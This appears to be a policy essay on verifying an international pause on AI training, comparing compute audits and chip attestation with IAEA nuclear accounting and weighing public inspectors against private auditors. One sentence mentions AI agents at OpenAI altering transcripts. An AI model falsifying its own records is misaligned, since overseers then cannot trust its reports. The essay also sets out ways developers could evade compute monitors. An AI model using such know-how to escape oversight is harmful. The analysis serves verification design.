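With hardware attestation, a chip contains a secret key that should never leave it. When the chip starts up, it checks which software it is loading and uses the key to sign a statement about that software. Anyone can then use a matching public key from the manufacturer to confirm that the statement came from a genuine chip.

Baker and colleagues describe how this could be extended to training. When loading a job, a developer would have to label it as training or as running a model, and specify where in memory the parameters and data were. The chip would issue a certificate describing the work, and the auditor could check the label against what the chip recorded.

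A compute audit could gain most from a better figure for utilisation, which no outside record could supply in the constructed case. A chip-signed count of operations would narrow the range of possible totals without relying on logs the developer could edit.

However, the signature is only as trustworthy as the chip. Baker and colleagues point out that attackers have found ways around similar protections that hardware companies tried before. Certificates cover only chips that have the feature, and a developer could withhold certificates for work it didn't want to declare. The auditor would therefore need a complete list of chips and an explanation for every period without a certificate.

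At AAL-4, Brundage and colleagues would also have inspectors take some chips apart to look for tampering, which destroys them. By the sampling formula, if 1% of the fleet had been altered, inspectors would have to destroy about 300 chips to have a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip. At $30,000 per chip, as assumed earlier, that would cost about $9 million. If 5% had been altered, they would need to destroy only 59 chips, at a cost of about $1.8 million.

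AAL-4 is still some way off. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a December survey by a self-described non-expert, finds that the technical tools aren't ready to deploy. It suggests that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites.

A complete ban on training might be easier to verify than a cap, because chips would only be allowed to run approved models. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, describes checking the training itself as arguably harder technically, but notes that it would allow some training to continue. A moratorium with exemptions would need this harder check, so the early 2027 date for AAL-3 looks optimistic.

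### Work that would still need a person

Even if all these tools worked, someone would have to decide what the results meant for the declaration. A re-run can confirm how many operations a segment took, but not whether an earlier experiment belonged to the same project or counted toward the legal total. An auditor would have to read the plans and talk to the people who ran the experiments to settle those questions.

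Checking the data takes similar judgement. A matching re-run can show that the developer trained on a particular file, but not where the file came from, whether the supplier was honest about its contents or whether a document falls under a ban on biological data. To find out, the auditor would have to contact suppliers and have specialists read samples.

Failed checks also need investigation, because a faulty chip, a software update or a false record could each make a re-run's result differ from the recorded one. An engineer who knew the system could re-run the segment on different hardware and look for a fault before the authority took action.

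Hashing a record that is already false, like the transcripts that AI agents altered at OpenAI, only preserves the error. Re-running part of the training would expose a false checkpoint, but not a training job that someone had labelled as research and left out of the declaration. Reading the job's code might reveal it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* expects that if developers change how they train models, inspectors with access to code will remain useful but some automated checks will stop working.

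People also have to set up the technical checks. Kimpson found that if the operator trains a model while the sensor is learning what permitted work looks like, the monitor can miss later training without any sign that something is wrong. An auditor should therefore control the machines while the sensor learns. Someone also has to visit data centres to confirm that the listed chips are there and look for unlisted ones.

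The close contact this requires could weaken an auditor's independence. Under AAL-3, the lead auditor would work with one developer for several years. Chiodo worries that auditors who have desks at a company and go out drinking with its staff will find it hard to criticise them, and the law professor Lilian Edwards told Krywko that embedding auditors was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Rotating the on-site auditors would help. The authority could also give the re-runs to a separate team that never meets the developer's staff, since that team would need only the committed files and a secure place to run them.

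## Public inspectors and nuclear material accounting

An auditor who works inside one developer for years may lose the distance the job requires, whoever pays the fee. A government could send its own inspectors instead. For decades, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has checked what states declare about their uranium and plutonium. Its work is a better guide to a moratorium than an ordinary company audit because its inspectors have no commercial client and some of the governments they deal with may be hiding a bomb programme.

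### From the plant's books to the inspector's samples

The operator of a nuclear plant measures the material that enters and leaves, and its government reports the figures to the IAEA. Inspectors compare these reports with the plant's own records. The operator also takes an inventory of all the material on site, usually once a year, and inspectors check it.

The result is a figure called "material unaccounted for", or MUF. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) gives the equation:

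MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

Material unaccounted for (MUF) equals PB + X − Y − PE, where PB is the stock at the beginning of the period, X the additions, Y the removals and PE the measured stock at the end. A plant that starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 500 kg and ships 480 kg should have 120 kg left. If the measured stock is 117 kg, the MUF is 3 kg.

For fuel rods and other countable items, the material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero. For liquids and powders, the IAEA expects some MUF because instruments are imprecise and material sticks inside pipes, so it tests whether measurement error could explain the amount.

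Inspectors also weigh containers, measure their radiation and send samples to the IAEA's laboratories. Seals and cameras then show whether anyone has opened or moved a container since the last check, so inspectors don't have to measure it again. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) quotes the agency's count of more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals.

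A dishonest operator might replace fuel with dummies, or borrow material from another plant until the inspectors leave. A developer could similarly truck chips between data centres before a count. Recording serial numbers and counting every site on the same day would make this harder.

### Why the threshold is a fixed weight

The IAEA plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. For plutonium this is 8 kg, whatever the size of the facility. A percentage limit, like the one for European carbon emissions, would let a bigger plant lose enough material for more bombs.

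The fixed weight is very demanding at a large plant. Rokkasho, in northern Japan, is designed to extract plutonium from up to 800 tonnes of spent nuclear fuel a year. Greenpeace's *New Japanese plutonium plant to increase proliferation risk* (2002) puts its possible output at up to 8,000 kg of plutonium a year. The IAEA's expected measurement uncertainty for this type of plant is 1%, which would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

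Estimates of the output vary, perhaps partly because some count only the forms of plutonium that split most easily. Sekiguchi (2014) gives 4,000 kg, and the campaign group WISE International gives about 9,000 kg. Japan's electricity companies say 6,600 kg, according to SRS Watch (2023). One percent of the output is therefore between 40 and 90 kg, or 5 to 11 significant quantities, so the problem is serious even on the lowest estimate.

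The 1% figure also understates the problem, because it is one standard deviation and larger errors are common. If the IAEA accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants a 95% chance of noticing a diversion (the removal of declared material for weapons), the missing amount has to be about 3.3 standard deviations, assuming errors follow a normal distribution. At 8,000 kg a year, that is roughly 260 kg, or 33 significant quantities.

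Honest errors can be large too. In January 2003, Dawn reported that, according to a Japanese official, the older Tokai plant had extracted 6,890 kg of plutonium since 1977, 206 kg less than estimated. The shortfall was about 3%, or nearly 26 significant quantities. According to UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms* (2003), the IAEA acknowledged that nobody had adequately measured the material going to waste storage, but remained confident that none had gone missing.

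*Japan's Separated Plutonium Inventory*, by the Japanese anti-nuclear group CNIC, points out that small yearly differences can add up to more than a significant quantity. The Japanese government replies that seals and surveillance also matter. That is fair, but it means confidence in Tokai rested heavily on evidence other than the plutonium count.

The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* draws the harsher conclusion that governments should forbid such plants unless inspectors can credibly detect every significant diversion. The same American group's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* notes that the IAEA accepted its numerical detection goals in 1977 as provisional guidelines rather than requirements. An AI authority could likewise have a strict threshold but accounts too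 imprecise to enforce it.

### How inspectors cope with the error

One response is to draw up the balance more often, which the IAEA calls near-real-time accountancy. If a plant handles 8,000 kg evenly over a year and closes its accounts monthly, each balance covers about 667 kg, and a 1% error is 6.7 kg. The smallest sudden diversion with a 95% chance of detection falls from about 260 kg to 22 kg. This simple calculation leaves out the difficulty of measuring plutonium inside running equipment.

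Slow diversion is harder to catch. If each month's error is independent, the errors partly cancel out and the total error for the year is about 23 kg. If one badly calibrated instrument causes them all, they add up to the original 80 kg.

The agency therefore combines accounting with other evidence. Johnson and Ehinger (2010), in *Designing and Operating for Safeguards*, describe a 1988–1992 forum of more than 50 experts on large plants like Rokkasho. The forum recommended an on-site laboratory for the inspectors, independent instruments where possible, and two separate surveillance systems for material that would be hard to remeasure. When the IAEA reviewed Rokkasho's design, it identified just under 100 vessels that mattered for its checks. For the most important ones, inspectors watched three complete calibrations.

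Inspectors have to understand how the operator takes a measurement as well as the result. At a small German plant in Karlsruhe, the IAEA learned that the operator was filtering samples before analysis, so nobody measured any plutonium in the undissolved particles (Ehinger and Johnson, *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards*, 2009). A compute inspector should likewise find out which operations a chip's performance counter doesn't count.

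At Tokai, the IAEA had little or no say in the early design, and its first attempts to retrofit equipment were inadequate or unusable. At Rokkasho, it saw the plans early, but the operator's contracts made changes difficult and the agency couldn't yet specify what it needed. Governments could avoid some of these problems by requiring space for meters, cameras and network sensors in building permits for large data centres. They would first have to decide what inspectors need, and that may take longer than building the data centre.

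### The same arithmetic for chips

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose banning training runs above 10^24 FLOP. A run of that size would take about 694,000 chip-hours, or 0.08% of the yearly total for the hypothetical fleet of 100,000 chips. Similarly, 8 kg of plutonium is 0.1% of 8,000 kg. But plutonium accountants expect an error of about 1%, while the hypothetical compute audit left 5% of chip-hours unexplained, enough for 63 runs of that size.

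The speed of detection matters as well. The IAEA estimates that a state would need one to three weeks to turn pure plutonium compounds into metal parts for a bomb, and uses such estimates to decide how quickly it must detect a diversion. At the speed assumed in the constructed audit, 5,000 hidden chips could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in just under six days. An annual audit would probably discover the run long after the developer had copied the model elsewhere.

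Chips are easier to account for than plutonium because inspectors can count them, like fuel rods, and somebody should be able to explain any that are missing. Inspectors would have to measure the chips' use, as they would liquid in a pipe. During a halt, they could switch off and seal spare chips to remove them from the calculation. Seals and cameras on working chips would show that nobody had moved them, but not what they were computing.

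### Iraq's correct but incomplete declaration

Iraq had agreed to declare its nuclear material, and IAEA inspectors regularly checked what it declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, it emerged that Iraq also had a large secret weapons programme, partly near the research sites under inspection, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), a report for the US Congress. The declared material was largely where Iraq had said it was, but inspectors had little means of checking whether the declaration was complete.

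In 1993 the IAEA began a reform programme to check both. It already had the legal authority for some of the new measures, but others required new authority, which led to the Model Additional Protocol of 1997. A state that accepts the protocol has to report on, among other things, its uranium mines and exports of specialised equipment, and let inspectors look for undeclared material. Scher and colleagues put the number of such states at 144 in June 2025.

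The IAEA can now conclude that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use, not just the material at declared sites. It first drew such a conclusion in 1999, and it does not claim that these conclusions are absolutely certain.

The IAEA's member states took six years after the Gulf War to agree on the Model Additional Protocol, and each state still had to accept it. An equivalent protocol for AI would make companies report large purchases of chips and electricity, and let inspectors enter suspicious, undeclared buildings. A compute treaty should include these powers from the start, since a government with something to hide is unlikely to grant them later.

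### Who would verify an AI halt

Scher and colleagues would have governments do most of the checking of training runs. The United States and China would lead a coalition with its own technical body. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the host government would report the code, data and estimated compute in advance. Inspectors representing both countries would have to be present at the data centre and approve the run in writing. The run in the constructed audit is about 41 times the upper limit, so it would be illegal unless the technical body granted an exception.

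Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 together in 2025, would have to be at a declared site under continuous monitoring. Monitoring could include resident inspectors, cameras, power measurements and re-running declared work. If the technical body couldn't establish what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off, whereas a company auditor who can't establish this can only refuse to sign.

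The draft's articles on training, chips and research give private audit firms no role. The draft mentions "embedded auditors" in organisations whose work resembles banned research, but the United States and China would supply these auditors.

Other proposals are less specific. Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence*, drew on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which both rely on inspectors from international bodies. Baker and colleagues include whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence among their six layers of verification, but don't specify who should run the system. Dean and Larsen would have a third-party auditor, which could be a private firm, check companies' workload logs.

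The UN Scientific Advisory Board comes closest to giving private companies a formal role. It lists audits as one of four ways to verify AI, alongside software, hardware and whistleblowers. It also describes a system in which cloud companies would confirm that a developer had notified its government before selling it large amounts of computing power, much as banks check their customers' identities. This would be cheap to set up, but it wouldn't work for developers that own their data centres.

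### The case for inspectors

Public inspectors can have powers that no contract gives an auditor. A law can let them enter a building without the owner's consent and can punish anyone who obstructs them. Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could also treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, as nuclear rules do. Scher and colleagues would require access to a suspected site within 24 hours and would let officials inspect people and vehicles leaving it in the meantime.

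Governments can also give inspectors intelligence. Member states have passed satellite images and documents to the IAEA, including some about undeclared enrichment in Iran. They would be much less willing to share such material with an accounting firm, which may need it to find a secret cluster.

Public inspectors may still have clients. Under the draft agreement, the United States and China would fund the technical body, appoint and recall its director, and each have a veto over its decisions. They would therefore control the organisation that inspected them. As a safeguard, each would run its own verification of the other. This might satisfy both of them, but it would give third countries little assurance about either.

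The draft's rule on surprise visits is a more obvious weakness. Every member of the executive council would have to agree to these "challenge inspections", and at first the only members would be the United States and China. Either could block an inspection on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its executive council vote to stop it.

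### The case for private auditors

Private firms could probably start sooner than public inspectors. The IAEA began planning for Rokkasho in 1987, and the plant didn't begin testing with spent fuel until 2006. Construction took up much of that time, but Ehinger and Johnson also mention that it is hard to maintain continuity when the international staff keeps changing. Companies can hire engineers quickly and pay them more than most governments do, although Britain has recruited technical staff for its AI Security Institute.

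Developers also have good reason to distrust foreign inspectors. Under the draft agreement, an American company would have to show its training code and data to the technical body, which would pass everything it received to both Washington and Beijing. Although inspectors couldn't remove data from the site, they could remember what they read. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the risks of leaks and of America losing its lead, and consider both worth accepting to prevent superintelligence, but a government less worried about it would probably refuse to accept them.

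A private auditor could promise to keep the code confidential from every government, but its home government could order it to hand over its files.

Private verifiers were once useful in the nuclear industry. At the West Valley plant in New York, where the IAEA first inspected reprocessing in 1969, electricity companies often sent independent agents to watch the plant process their fuel. The agents recorded measurements and sometimes had samples analysed elsewhere, and the IAEA later adopted similar methods. The agents worked for the plant's customers, who had a financial interest in an accurate count. Training runs rarely have such a customer, so an authority would have to hire the auditor instead.

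### Combining them, and whether a rival would agree

Within one country, public inspectors and private auditors could divide the work. Scher and colleagues note that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant. Two inspectors at each large data centre could count chips, guard the meters and enter locked rooms. The auditors, assigned and paid by the authority, could reconcile the logs and decide which experiments belonged to a declared run. The inspectors would need enough technical training to notice when the auditors had missed something.

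The IAEA approves laboratories in member states to analyse samples, but its own staff draw the conclusions. An AI inspectorate could similarly pay approved firms to re-run training segments or search datasets, but decide for itself whether a developer had complied.

A rival state would be unlikely to rely solely on an auditor licensed by the developer's own government. If the US government licensed the auditor, Chinese officials would suspect that it could threaten the auditor's licence or order it to keep quiet, and American officials would suspect the same of an auditor licensed by China. An auditor from a third country would be less exposed to this pressure, but might have no staff who had operated a large computing cluster.

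The rival might accept the auditor if foreign inspectors also checked its work. In the nuclear system, the operator keeps the accounts, its government checks them and the IAEA then makes independent measurements. A licensed auditor could do the government's checks. Foreign inspectors would then test the auditor's certificate by repeating parts of the audit that they chose themselves. Even a modest random sample would probably expose an auditor that had falsified 5% of its results.

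Both sides would also have to trust the equipment. The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests neutral data centres that rival states build and guard together, where inspectors could repeat sensitive work. Brundage and colleagues' "treaty-grade" audits would need comparable protection against tampering. Until such sites exist, foreign inspectors would have to re-run the segments on the developer's machines, or the developer would have to send its model off-site.

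Joint teams would be simpler to arrange. For challenge inspections, Scher and colleagues would use only people whom both the inspected state and the requesting state had approved. These could include private specialists as well as officials. A state with something to hide might reject everyone who understood large clusters, so the treaty should limit how many people each state can reject.
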